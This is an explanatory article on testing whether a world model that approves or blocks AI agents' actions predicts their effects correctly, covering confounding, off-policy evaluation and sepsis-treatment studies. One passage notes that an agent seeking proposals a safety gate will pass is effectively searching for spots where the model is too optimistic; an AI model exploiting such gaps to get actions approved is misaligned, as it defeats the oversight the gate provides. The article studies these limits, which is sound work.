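# Testing a world model's predictions about actions before it is trusted to approve them

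## Why predicting what happens is different from predicting what an action will do

A world model predicts how an environment, such as a road, a hospital ward or a computer desktop, will change, given its state and the actions that people or machines take in it. Engineers have long written such models by hand, for aircraft controllers and for the spread of epidemics, but most recent ones are neural networks trained on recordings of past events. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count at least six kinds of object now called world models, including generators of future video. They distinguish a broad definition (anything that predicts future states of the world) from a narrow one (a model that can be used to find out what would happen if an agent chose a particular action). A model that meets the broad definition by generating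 excellent video can still be a poor guide to action.

The narrow reading matters most when a world model's predictions decide whether a proposed action may go ahead. Such a model is called an action-licensing world model. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, is about to publish a statistical report that still contains private identifiers. The world model predicts a privacy breach, a gate blocks the step, and the agent has to propose a new version, which goes through the same check. The example comes from *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studies gates of this kind. One system it draws on is *SafePred* (2026), a guardrail for agents that operate a computer.

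Zhao's team ran four language models as agents, with and without a gate, on digital office work and simulated household tasks. In the office work, the gate raised all four models' scores for following safety rules by roughly 3 to 10 points out of 100. In the household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20% to 33% for one model and fell for the other three. The team then inverted the predictions given to one office agent's gate. The agent's safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, but its task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. A gate that obstructs nearly all work will also obstruct most of the harm, so a good safety record for the whole system is poor evidence that its world model predicts well. The predictions need to be tested separately.

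### A guarantee relative to a model

The need for such a test is clearest in guaranteed safe AI, a family of proposals that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) brought under one definition with three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against the specification and produces a proof or, failing that, an upper bound on the probability of a violation. No output of the AI system reaches the world without the verifier's approval.

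In the formal version, a policy is a rule that chooses actions from what is known at the time. The world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. Using a set lets it express ignorance as well as chance. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the number falls in the permitted range. This calculation doesn't include the real environment, so if *m* wrongly predicts that an action is harmless, the action will cause harm even if the proof is flawless.

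Dalrymple and colleagues quantify this dependence in a footnote. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a policy that provably meets the specification inside the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37%. Raising it to 99% over the same number of steps requires an ε of about one in a hundred thousand. The proof does not supply ε, so somebody has to measure it or argue for it, and it has to cover the actions the policy will actually take, which may be very different from those in any existing record.

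This is in slight tension with the paper's main argument, which is that empirical testing alone cannot give high assurance. The argument is strong where the laws of physics fix the world model. But the paper concedes that hand-built models may be out of reach for systems that deal with human users or the world economy, and if a model is learned from data, its accuracy is again an empirical question. The paper answers the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, but it leaves open how anyone would find out whether the assumptions hold.

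### Observing and intervening

Developers usually check a learned model by comparing its predictions with records held back from training. This tests its estimate of P(outcome | action), the probability of the outcome among cases in which the action occurred. Deciding whether to permit the action requires P(outcome | do(action)), the probability of the outcome if someone sets the action from outside, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) illustrates the difference with a barometer. Rain is more likely when the reading is low, but pushing the needle down does not cause rain.

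Few people would make this mistake with a barometer, but it is much harder to see in a table of hospital records. For example, the table might cover 2,000 patients with one disease, half of them severe cases and half mild. Doctors gave a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| Patients | Got the drug | Of these, survived | No drug | Of these, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 480 (60%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
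| Mild | 200 | 190 (95%) | 800 | 720 (90%) |
| All | 1,000 | 670 (67%) | 1,000 | 820 (82%) |

The drug raises survival by ten percentage points for severe patients and five for mild patients. Yet in the bottom row, 67% survive with the drug and 82% without it, because the doctors gave it mostly to people who were already more likely to die.

To find what would happen if everyone got the drug, keep the survival rates inside each group and change only the weights:

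- P(survival | drug) = 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%
- P(survival | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 95% = 77.5%
- P(survival | no drug) = 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%
- P(survival | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%

Learning that a patient got the drug is evidence that the case is severe, since 80% of those who got it were severe cases. Giving the drug to everybody provides no such evidence, so the weights return to the half-and-half mix of the whole population. In a causal diagram, the intervention deletes the arrow from severity to the drug and leaves the other arrows in place. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) removes an arrow in the same way in its example of a garden sprinkler. Seeing the sprinkler on suggests a dry season, but turning it on oneself gives no evidence about the season.

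A world model trained on files that don't record severity will predict 67% survival with the drug and 82% without it. New records will match those predictions as long as the same doctors keep treating the same mix of patients. But if the model is used to approve prescriptions, it will reject every prescription for the drug because it predicts 82% survival without it, and only 70% of patients will survive. That is 1,400 of the 2,000 patients, compared with 1,490 under the doctors' old habits and 1,550 if everyone had received the drug. Because the hospital's files don't include severity, no test on them could have revealed the error beforehand.

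Severity in this example is a confounder, a factor that influences both the action taken and the outcome. The doctors' prescribing habits are the logging policy, which produced the historical data. "Give it to everyone" is a target policy, the new policy whose results someone wants to predict. The historical data are misleading because switching from the logging policy to the target policy changes which patients receive each action.

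### Why more records may not help

Collecting more data or training a bigger model does not fix this problem, as Song and Cai (2026) prove in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*. Their setting is software made of interacting modules, such as a shop's payment and shipping services. An agent that has seen many payment updates followed by shipments may predict that sequence accurately and still be wrong about what happens to the shipment when it changes the payment itself. Song and Cai show that even the best possible predictor of the observational data, the one that unlimited records would yield, has a squared error under intervention of at least the squared distance between its forecast and the true average result of the intervention. In the drug example, that distance is 10.5 points for treatment and 12 for non-treatment. For a linear version of the problem, they give an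 explicit lower bound on the error, which depends on how strongly the hidden factor affects the outcome and not on the number of records. The bias also passes to anything downstream, where it can grow, shrink or cancel out.

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) illustrates the problem with a coin flip. A demonstrator sees the coin and picks action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails, but the learner never sees the coin. The outcome could depend on the action, or it could depend only on the coin, with the action having no effect. Both cases produce the same log, in which half the entries are "action 0, outcome 0" and half are "action 1, outcome 1". Forcing action 1 regardless of the coin would make the outcome 1 every time in the first case, but only half the time in the second. The learner can't tell from the log which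 case it is in, however much computing power it has.

These cases are constructed, but they are closer to the rule than the exception. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) sort causal questions into three layers, for seeing, doing and imagining what would have happened otherwise. They prove that data from a lower layer almost always leave the answers at a higher one undetermined. To get from seeing to doing, one has to add knowledge about how the system works or intervene.

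Sometimes a model can learn what an action will do from logged data. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) states that conditioning on an action equals intervening only when the logged action carries no information about the world beyond the history the model already has. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives the example of a boat. If an autopilot steers from the same camera that feeds the model, with some random variation added, its log is enough to learn the rudder's effect. But if a skipper feels the current and steers against it, the rudder movements depend on a current that the model cannot see, and the model will not separate the rudder's effect from the water's.

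People who decide on other people's treatment are usually more like the skipper. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use the example of a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol and more likely to find work even without the programme, but their motivation is seldom recorded. Yu and colleagues count fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop robots among the favourable cases, because their logs capture everything the controller knew. Models trained on videos of people are worse off, because another model has to guess the actions from the footage.

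Logs can also fail for lack of overlap, the condition that the data contain the actions to be evaluated, in the situations where they would be taken. The log of an autopilot that never turns hard contains no evidence about hard turns, even if the autopilot has no private information. In another of Yu's constructions, the logging policy always picks the same one of two actions, and the neglected action is the best choice in one world and the worst in the other. Anyone who learns from the log alone must act the same way in both worlds and, on a scale from 0 to 1, will score at least 0.25 below the best result in one of them. Trying the neglected action once removes this loss.

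Thin overlap can damage the model as well as the data. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes how a network trained on logged actions that hardly vary can stop responding to its action input and forecast only what usually came next. This would be a bad failure in a licensing model, because a reckless proposal would receive the same reassuring forecast as a routine one. Inspecting the data can reveal missing overlap but not hidden confounding, because, as *Counterfactual World Models* notes, factual data cannot confirm that the logged actions depended only on information available to the model.

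### Three questions to put to a licensing model

Confounding is one obstacle to knowing whether a model predicts an action's effect correctly. Another is that averages can hide the cases that matter. If 5 actions in 100 are harmful, a model that approves every action is right 95% of the time. Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem when they scored seven prediction models on recorded agent runs. Overall accuracy was fairly high, but the models missed many risks. For several models, the share of risks caught dropped sharply after the first step, even where accuracy held steady.

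A model may be free of confounding on every logged action and still have to extrapolate when a new policy takes actions outside the logged range. Yu treats avoiding confounding and extrapolating to new actions as separate requirements. The distinction is likely to matter a great deal when a model is used to approve actions, because an agent that searches for proposals the gate will pass is also searching, intentionally or not, for places where the model is too optimistic. Logged decisions can support estimates for some new policies, but only to the extent that those policies' actions overlap with the logged ones.

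A model's predictions may stop holding once it is in general use, because widespread use can change the behaviour it predicts, an effect known as performativity. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without a safety driver stepping in. That record is evidence of a low failure rate on the same roads, unless human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

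High-quality evidence for one answer may not support another. A large randomized trial of the drug would establish the 77.5% and 70% figures beyond reasonable doubt for patients like those it enrolled. It would provide little evidence about a double dose, and perhaps less about a hospital system in which every doctor relied on the model.

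## What logged decisions can show about a new policy

A hospital that is considering a new treatment rule usually has thousands of records from patients treated under the old one. Off-policy evaluation uses such records to estimate how the new rule, called the target policy, would perform before anyone uses it. For an action-licensing world model, the target policy is the agent's behaviour with the gate in place, including whatever the agent does instead of the actions the gate blocks. If off-policy evaluation were reliable for such policies, developers could test a gate without exposing anybody to its mistakes. It is fairly reliable for single decisions and for policies that stay close to the old one, but over long sequences of decisions, too few records tend to match what the target policy would do.

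### Reweighting the record

The basic method, importance sampling, weights the logged records so that the log resembles one the target policy would have produced. Each record's weight is the probability that the target policy would take the logged action, divided by the probability that the logging policy would take it.

Suppose that this time the files on the 2,000 patients in the drug example do record severity. The target policy gives everyone the drug. Doctors gave it to 80% of severe cases, so each treated severe patient gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. They gave it to only 20% of mild cases, so each treated mild patient stands in for five and gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. Untreated patients get a weight of zero. Among the treated, 480 severe and 190 mild patients survived, so the estimated survival rate is (480 × 1.25 + 190 × 5) / 2,000 = 77.5%, which is the correct rate under the intervention.

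The correction costs information. Half the patients no longer count, and 200 mild cases carry as much weight as 800 severe ones. The effective sample size measures the loss:

ESS = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

This equals *n* when all *n* weights are equal and 1 when one record has all the weight. In the example it is 2,000² / 6,250 = 640, so the reweighted log gives an estimate about as precise as one from 640 patients at a hospital that gave everyone the drug.

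Importance sampling needs overlap, because the records can't show the results of an action that the logging policy never took. It also needs the correct probability of each logged action, which goes in the denominator of the weight. An automated system can record these probabilities as it acts, but doctors don't, so analysts have to estimate the doctors' policy from the same records. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) points out that errors in that estimate bias the result. If the records omit severity, the doctors appear to treat half of all patients at random, so every treated patient gets a weight of 2. The result is then 67%, the same as the confounded figure, and none of the estimators below corrects this error.

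### Twenty decisions in a row

Most agents and most doctors make many decisions about the same case. The weight of a whole record is then the product of the ratios at every step,

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / β(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / β(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / β(a_T|s_T)],

where π is the target policy, β is the logging policy, and *s* and *a* are the state and action at each of *T* steps. The estimate is the average, over all records, of the weight times the outcome. It is unbiased, which means that if the hospital could produce the log over and over again, the estimates would average out to the true value.

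That property is weak when few records match the target policy. Suppose the target policy always picks one definite action and clinicians pick the same one half the time at each of 20 steps. A record counts only if it matches at every step, which happens once in 2²⁰, about one in a million. The table shows how many matches to expect among 19,275 patients, the number in a sepsis study described below.

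| Agreement at each step | Records that match at all 20 steps | Expected matches in 19,275 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.02 |
| 70% | 0.08% | 15 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 222 |
| 90% | 12% | 2,343 |
| 95% | 36% | 6,910 |

At 50% agreement, about 98 logs in 100 would contain no matching patients, and the estimate would be zero. Nearly all the others would contain one match, with a weight of 1,048,576. If survival scores +100 and death −100, that patient would move the estimate to about +5,400 or −5,400. The zeros and these impossible values average out to the right answer over many logs, but a hospital has only one. At 90% agreement, over 2,000 patients would match, each with a weight of about 8, and the estimate would be usable.

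The toy calculation is typical. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2020) prove in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that, under fairly standard conditions, the variance of ordinary importance sampling grows exponentially with the number of steps, at a rate that depends on how much the two policies differ. They also show that as the sequence gets longer, the weighted outcome of almost every record shrinks to zero, and the whole average comes from a few very rare records.

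### Getting more from the same log

Statisticians have several ways to reduce the waste. In the table below, λ(t) is the product of the ratios from step 1 to step *t*, with λ(0) = 1, and r(t) is the reward at step *t*.

| Estimator | Quantity to average over the records |
|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | λ(T) × [r(1) + … + r(T)] |
| Per-decision | λ(1)r(1) + λ(2)r(2) + … + λ(T)r(T) |
| Weighted | Either of the above, divided by the sum of the weights instead of by *n* |
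| Doubly robust | The sum over *t* of λ(t)[r(t) − q(t)] + λ(t−1)v(t) |
| Marginalized | μ(1)r(1) + μ(2)r(2) + … + μ(T)r(T) |

A reward at step 3 cannot depend on a choice at step 10, so per-decision importance sampling multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that reward's step. This can reduce the variance of the estimate when rewards arrive along the way. If the only reward is survival at the end, all terms but the last are zero and the formula reduces to ordinary importance sampling. Even with intermediate rewards, the variance can increase. Liu's team worked out a two-step example in which it is 0.245 for the per-decision version and 0.12 for the ordinary one.

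Weighted importance sampling makes the estimate a weighted average of observed outcomes, so it can't fall outside their range. This introduces some bias, which shrinks as matching records accumulate. With very few matches, the estimate looks sensible but isn't informative. For example, if only one patient matches, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

The doubly robust estimator starts from a model's forecast and uses the logged outcomes to correct it. The term q(t) is the model's forecast of the reward still to come after the logged action, and v(t) is its forecast just before that action, averaged over the actions the target policy might take. *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Kallus and Uehara, 2019) explains that the estimate converges on the true value if either the ratios or the forecasts are right. Good forecasts also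 reduce the variance, because the large weights then multiply small forecasting errors instead of whole outcomes.

Marginalized importance sampling avoids the long product. Its weight μ(t) compares how often each policy would reach the logged state and take the logged action at step *t*, regardless of the earlier steps. A patient who reached a condition after heavy treatment can then stand in for one who reached it after light treatment. This is valid only if the process is Markov, meaning that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future.

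### The sepsis study

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, tried four such estimators on real intensive-care data from 19,275 patients with sepsis, organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Every four hours, for up to 20 steps, a policy chose a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. Each dose had five levels, which made 25 possible actions. The reward at the end was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. The team sorted the patients' conditions into 750 clusters and derived a policy from 80% of the records using reinforcement learning, which trains a program to choose actions that maximize a reward. They estimated the policy's value on the remaining 20%, and repeated the process for 50 random splits.

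The estimators were per-decision importance sampling, the doubly robust estimator, and a weighted version of each. The unweighted ones gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. The weighted ones gave believable values but supported different conclusions. Under the weighted doubly robust estimator, the learned policy appeared to beat the doctors. Under the weighted per-decision estimator, which uses no model, that advantage disappeared and never treating anyone appeared to be the best policy. This happened because the only records that match "never treat" at every step come from patients who weren't sick enough to need treatment.

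Gottesman's team also took an estimate directly from a model built on the training data. It varied far less than the others but was much too high. The scoring discounts rewards by 5% for each step of delay, and the average stay was 13 steps, so the actual mortality of 21% under the doctors' care corresponds to a value of about 30, and zero mortality to about 50. The model-based estimate was 70, which would require the policy to save every patient and roughly halve the average stay.

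All these numbers rested on little evidence. Of the 3,855 patients in the test data, an average of 25 had a weight above zero. (Gottesman's team call this count the effective sample size. The standard formula never gives a larger number than this count, and usually gives a smaller one.) Their stays averaged 3.7 steps, so a few short stays had to represent long courses of intensive care. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action in each state matched only 167 patients.

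The learned policy had a dangerous flaw that such estimates could easily miss. It tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. With hardly any records of similar patients who received minimal treatment, the algorithm rated that option as better. A world model with the same gap in its data would approve withholding treatment from the patients who need it most.

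Instead of using importance weights, researchers sometimes plot mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommends. If mortality is lowest where the difference is zero, the policy looks good. Gottesman and colleagues drew this curve for their learned policy and for two bad ones, random dosing and no treatment. All three curves had the same U shape, largely because sicker patients get higher doses and die more often. A useless policy can therefore produce this pattern, which should lower confidence in a well-known result for the AI Clinician, a sepsis policy published in 2018 that drew on records of 96,156 patients. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) reports that mortality was lowest among patients whose treatment agreed with the AI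 Clinician's recommendations.

### Limits on every estimator

A better formula might seem to be the answer, but there are limits that no formula can overcome. Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, ask how well the best possible estimator can do in the worst case consistent with what the analyst knows. For a single decision, they prove that its mean squared error is at least

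¼ × R² × π(B)² × p(B)

for any set *B* of actions, where *R* is the range of possible average rewards, π(B) is the probability that the target policy picks an action from *B*, and p(B) is the probability that the log contains no such action. If the target policy always takes an action that the logging policy never took, both probabilities are 1 and the bound is R²/4. Someone who ignores the data and guesses the middle of the range does exactly as well.

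The second part of the bound covers actions that the logging policy rarely takes. If the logging policy takes an action 5% of the time and the target policy always takes it, the analyst needs about 20 times as many records as a direct trial would. Li and colleagues extend the argument to sequences by treating each trajectory as a single action. The number of possible trajectories multiplies with every step, and they note that an exponential dependence on trajectory length is unavoidable in some cases.

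Kallus and Uehara derive the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can achieve in large samples. Without the Markov property, this minimum generally grows exponentially with the number of steps, unless the two policies become increasingly alike over the sequence. With the Markov property and good overlap, it grows only with the square of the number of steps. Knowing the doctors' exact probabilities does not lower either limit. Recording those probabilities more accurately protects against bias but doesn't add the missing matches.

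Real systems have too many states to count, so analysts usually rely on a model that generalizes from one state to another, which adds another difficulty. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, make very generous assumptions. A list of *d* features describes every situation, the value of every policy is an exact linear function of those features, and the data cover all *d* directions as evenly as possible. For one decision, ordinary regression works well with a modest amount of data. For a sequence of *T* decisions, even a rough estimate needs a number of records that grows at least in proportion to (d/2)ᵀ. With ten features and 20 decisions, that expression is about 95 trillion.

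The hard cases in this proof are small, with two actions and a number of states proportional to *d* times *T*. They are hard because the estimate for each step feeds into the estimate for the step before it, and the error can multiply every time. Wang and colleagues think this can be avoided if the target policy is close to the logging policy or if the features satisfy much stronger assumptions. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out good estimates for a particular system. But a world model may be unable to evaluate a long plan even if it fits its data well and the data cover every kind of feature.

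### How often the Markov assumption rescues the estimate

Marginalized estimators are the best evidence that the exponential limits do not apply to all off-policy evaluation, only to processes that are not Markov and to data with the wrong kind of coverage. Yin and Wang (2020), in *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, prove that one version of the method has a squared error on the order of T²/n, an improvement on an earlier T³/n. For 20 steps, T² is 400, while an exponential factor such as 2²⁰ is about a million. Liu's team also find that the variance grows only with the square of the length if the marginalized ratios are bounded and the analyst knows them.

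Yin and Wang assume a finite list of states and actions, and a logging policy that visits all the states. Their guarantee applies once the number of records, n, exceeds 16 × ln(n) divided by the probability of the rarest combination of state and action at any step. The sepsis study had 750 states and 25 actions, which makes 18,750 combinations. Even if doctors had spread their patients evenly over all of them, the guarantee would require at least 4.6 million patients, nearly 240 times as many as the study had. The estimator may do well with fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Yin and Wang describe their setting as "relatively far away from real applications", where states may be continuous or partly hidden.

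An analyst could merge states until each has plenty of records, but coarser states are more likely to omit something that matters. Gottesman's team tried 100 clusters and repeated the procedure with different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatment choices, and the agreement fell to 14% with 200 clusters. If the clusters captured everything relevant about a patient, the recommendations should not depend so heavily on how the algorithm drew them.

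The opposite approach is to include more information in the state. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) treats the patient's true condition as hidden and uses a neural network to compress the whole history of measurements and treatments into 128 numbers. The analysis assumes that these numbers are a sufficient summary. Kallus and Uehara explain that any process becomes Markov if the state includes the entire history, but then hardly any two records share a state, the marginalized ratio equals the full product of ratios, and the exponential limit applies again.

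Adding detail to the state makes the Markov assumption more plausible, but it also leaves fewer records for each state, which makes overlap harder to satisfy. Both conditions can hold for a machine with a few dozen states and a complete log. They are much harder to satisfy together for patients, or for an agent that works with people and software it can only partly observe.

### Three patients' worth of evidence

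More recent studies use better methods but can still end up with very few usable records. Sun and Tang took 18,377 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis and varied only the length of a time step. To make the evaluation easier, they mixed 10% of the doctors' behaviour into each target policy, so that fewer weights would be zero, and capped the largest weights. On the same test set of about 2,750 stays, the effective sample size was 306 with eight-hour steps, 162 with four-hour steps, 81 with two-hour steps and 48 with one-hour steps. With shorter steps, a policy makes more decisions per stay and so has more chances to depart from what the doctors did.

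Sun and Tang also found that among candidate policies, the estimated value was close to a perfect 100 where the effective sample size was smallest, and fell as the sample size grew. Picking the policy with the highest estimate therefore tends to select one that the data provide little evidence about. Sun and Tang guarded against this by requiring a minimum effective sample size, which they had to set by hand because no standard exists. The developers of the AI Clinician had guarded against it differently. According to Riachi and colleagues, they derived 500 policies from 500 different clusterings of the patients and chose the one with the highest lower confidence bound, which is more careful than choosing the highest estimate but still means selecting the best of 500 noisy numbers.

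Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024) report two estimators side by side in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, which makes the study an unusually clear case. Dexmedetomidine is a sedative that may help prevent delirium, a state of acute confusion common in intensive care. The team trained a policy to set the dose every six hours, using 2,531 admissions at a hospital in Seoul, and tested it again on 274 admissions from a hospital in another country. The estimators were weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict the total future reward of following a given policy.

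| Data and estimator | Doctors' policy | Learned policy | Effective sample size for the learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, fitted Q-evaluation | −0.051 | 0.390 | (does not apply) |
| Seoul, weighted importance sampling | 0.283 | −0.475 (−3.197 to 1.222) | 3.33 of 2,531 |
| Second hospital, fitted Q-evaluation | −0.436 | 0.186 | (does not apply) |
| Second hospital, weighted importance sampling | −0.251 | 0.923 (0.005 to 2.667) | 8.00 of 274 |

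In Seoul, the two estimators rank the policies differently. The importance-sampling interval, shown in brackets, is too wide to show which is better, as expected with an effective sample size of three admissions. At the second hospital, both estimators rank the learned policy higher. Lee and colleagues count this as evidence for the policy, but an effective sample size of eight admissions is weak support for that conclusion. In the abstract, they report only the fitted Q-evaluation figures and say that further off-policy evaluation is needed.

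The estimates for the doctors' policy suggest that fitted Q-evaluation's narrow intervals are not a good reason to prefer it. Since the doctors produced the data, evaluating their policy requires no reweighting, and importance sampling should give essentially the average score their patients really had, 0.283. Fitted Q-evaluation gave −0.051. Across five subsets of the Seoul data, its estimate for the doctors ranged from −0.570 to 0.436, while the importance-sampling estimate stayed between 0.270 and 0.292. If both methods score outcomes in the same way, which any comparison between them assumes, the model was wrong by a third of a point on the one policy whose actual results are in the log. Using 0.283 as the doctors' score reduces the learned policy's advantage in Seoul from 0.441 to 0.107, even if one accepts the model's estimate for the learned policy.

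### Why the world model can't be its own test

With so few matching records, an analyst can instead run the target policy inside the world model, which requires no weights and can generate enough trajectories to make the average very precise. This is reasonable if the analyst already has good grounds to trust the model's predictions about the new actions, but it is circular as a test of those predictions. If the model wrongly predicts that an action is harmless, the gate will permit the action, and a simulation inside the same model will then show that permitting it did no harm. The sepsis estimate of 70 was an error of this kind. The analysts caught it only because they could convert the number into a death rate that was clearly implausible, and they would have missed a smaller exaggeration.

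Estimators that use real outcomes can also be circular. If every logged record departs from the target policy at the first step, λ(1) and all later products in the doubly robust formula are zero. Every term vanishes except v(1), which is the model's own forecast, so the outcomes of thousands of patients have no effect on the result. With a few matching records, the correction is small and noisy, which is why Gottesman's team found that the weighted doubly robust estimator overestimated the policy's value, as its model did. Marginalized estimators depend on a model in a similar way. Yin and Wang call them "essentially model-based" because they estimate how the system moves from state to state and compute the value from that.

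A separate model, trained only for evaluation, can expose mistakes specific to the world model, such as a bug or a badly trained network. But if both models were trained on the same log, the same actions are missing from their training data, so their agreement about a new action is weak evidence. It is more useful to publish the effective sample size with every estimate, along with the size of the correction that real outcomes made to the model's forecast.

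The best way to check an off-policy estimate is to use the policy on new cases and compare the results with the estimate. Few such checks exist for sepsis. In a May 2026 review, Nguyen and colleagues describe the evidence for learned fluid policies as mostly retrospective, and call the lack of prospective randomized trials of "AI clinicians" a major barrier to adoption. They do report prospective studies of sepsis warning systems, including one in five emergency departments where automated monitoring combined with remote consultations raised compliance with a standard set of treatments from 68.4% to 78.3%. But doctors still choose the treatment when they use a warning system, so this kind of success is not evidence that anyone can estimate the value of a new dosing policy from old records.

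How much the log can show about a new gate depends largely on whether the gate removes actions from the agent's repertoire or adds them. Suppose an agent works in 20 steps, a new gate would block 2% of the actions it now takes at each step, and after a refusal the agent chooses among its remaining options in the same proportions as before. About 67% of the logged runs then contain no blocked action. These runs all get the same weight, about 1.5, so a log of 10,000 runs has an effective sample size of nearly 6,700. That is enough to estimate quite precisely how often the gated agent would finish its task, or how often it would cause harm that the gate fails to prevent. The assumption about refusals fails if the agent responds to one by trying something it has never done before. If the gate would permit an action that the old rules prohibited, the log contains no instance of it, the R²/4 bound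 applies, and somebody has to try the action in a sandbox or in the real system.

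## What observational causal studies recover, checked against experiments

Trying an action on people can be slow, expensive or unethical, so epidemiologists and economists have developed ways to estimate its effect from records of people who happened to receive it. These observational methods rest on assumptions that researchers cannot confirm from the records. For several hundred observational estimates, though, researchers can now compare the result with a randomized experiment on the same question. In medicine, seven or eight estimates in ten agree with the trial, at least for the trials that researchers choose to imitate. In a large set of Facebook advertising campaigns, even the better of two methods gave median estimates roughly three to five times the median true effect.

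### Getting from records to effects

The calculation that replaced the misleading 67% in the drug example with the correct 77.5% is called back-door adjustment. Its general form is

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) × P(z),

where *a* is the action, *y* the outcome and *z* a combination of recorded background factors. In the drug example, *z* is just severity. A back door is a path in the causal diagram that links action and outcome through an arrow pointing into the action, as severity does in the hospital. The formula is correct if the recorded factors block every such path and none of them is a consequence of the action. Adjusting for blood pressure an hour after the dose, for example, could remove part of the drug's own effect.

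Imbens and Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, call the central assumption unconfoundedness. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, who got the treatment must be unrelated to how they would have fared without it. No data can establish this, because nobody observed how the treated people would have fared without treatment. Importance weighting needs the same assumption.

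An instrumental variable lets researchers estimate an action's effect without recording the confounder. It is an outside influence that changes the action and has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose deliveries of the drug are erratic, so doctors treat 60% of patients in weeks when it is plentiful and 40% in weeks when it is scarce, and 75.25% of patients survive in the plentiful weeks and 73.75% in the scarce ones. Treating 20 more patients in every 100 then saves 1.5 lives, so researchers can calculate the effect as 1.5 / 0.20 = 7.5 percentage points without knowing how ill each patient was.

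The method assumes that deliveries affect survival only through the drug and are unrelated to which patients arrive, and this assumption can't be tested. The division magnifies small violations of it. If weeks of shortage also have too few nurses, and this lowers survival by one point, the estimate rises by five points. The division also magnifies chance errors. With 1,000 patients in each kind of week, the standard error of the 7.5-point estimate would be about 10 points. The result also applies only to patients whose treatment depended on the deliveries (assuming a shortage never caused anyone to get the drug), and a gate may be used to judge treatments for quite different patients.

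In target trial emulation, investigators design an observational study by first writing the protocol of the randomized trial they would have liked to run, including who is eligible, which treatments they compare, when follow-up starts and what counts as an outcome (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Target trial emulation in oncology*). They then follow that protocol as closely as the records allow. The part that needs the most care is time zero, the single moment when a patient becomes eligible, enters a treatment group and starts to be followed.

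A mistake about time zero, the point when follow-up starts, can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients die in the first month after diagnosis, before anyone can start treatment. Half of the 900 survivors then get a drug that does nothing, and 90 patients die in each half. If the study counts from diagnosis and classes patients by whether they ever got the drug, it finds 20% mortality with the drug (90 of 450) and 35% without it (190 of 550). This is called immortal time bias because patients had to survive until treatment to be counted as treated. Huang and colleagues found that 30 of 54 emulations of cancer treatment trials were at risk of this bias, even though they used a framework meant to prevent it.

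A well-designed emulation removes this kind of error but not confounding. Investigators still have to adjust for recorded characteristics and assume they have recorded everything important.

### What remains without the assumptions

Suppose the hospital doesn't record severity and the analyst assumes nothing about who got the drug. In the hospital's files, 670 of 1,000 treated patients survived, as did 820 of 1,000 untreated patients. If everyone had received the drug, the 670 would still have survived, but anywhere from none to all of the 1,000 untreated patients might have. Survival under do(drug) is therefore between 670/2,000 = 33.5% and 1,670/2,000 = 83.5%. By the same reasoning, survival under do(no drug) is between 820/2,000 = 41% and 1,820/2,000 = 91%.

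At worst, the drug's effect is the lowest possible survival with it minus the highest possible survival without it, or 33.5 − 91 = −57.5 points. At best, it is 83.5 − 41 = +42.5 points. This range contains both the true effect, +7.5, and the misleading raw difference, −15.

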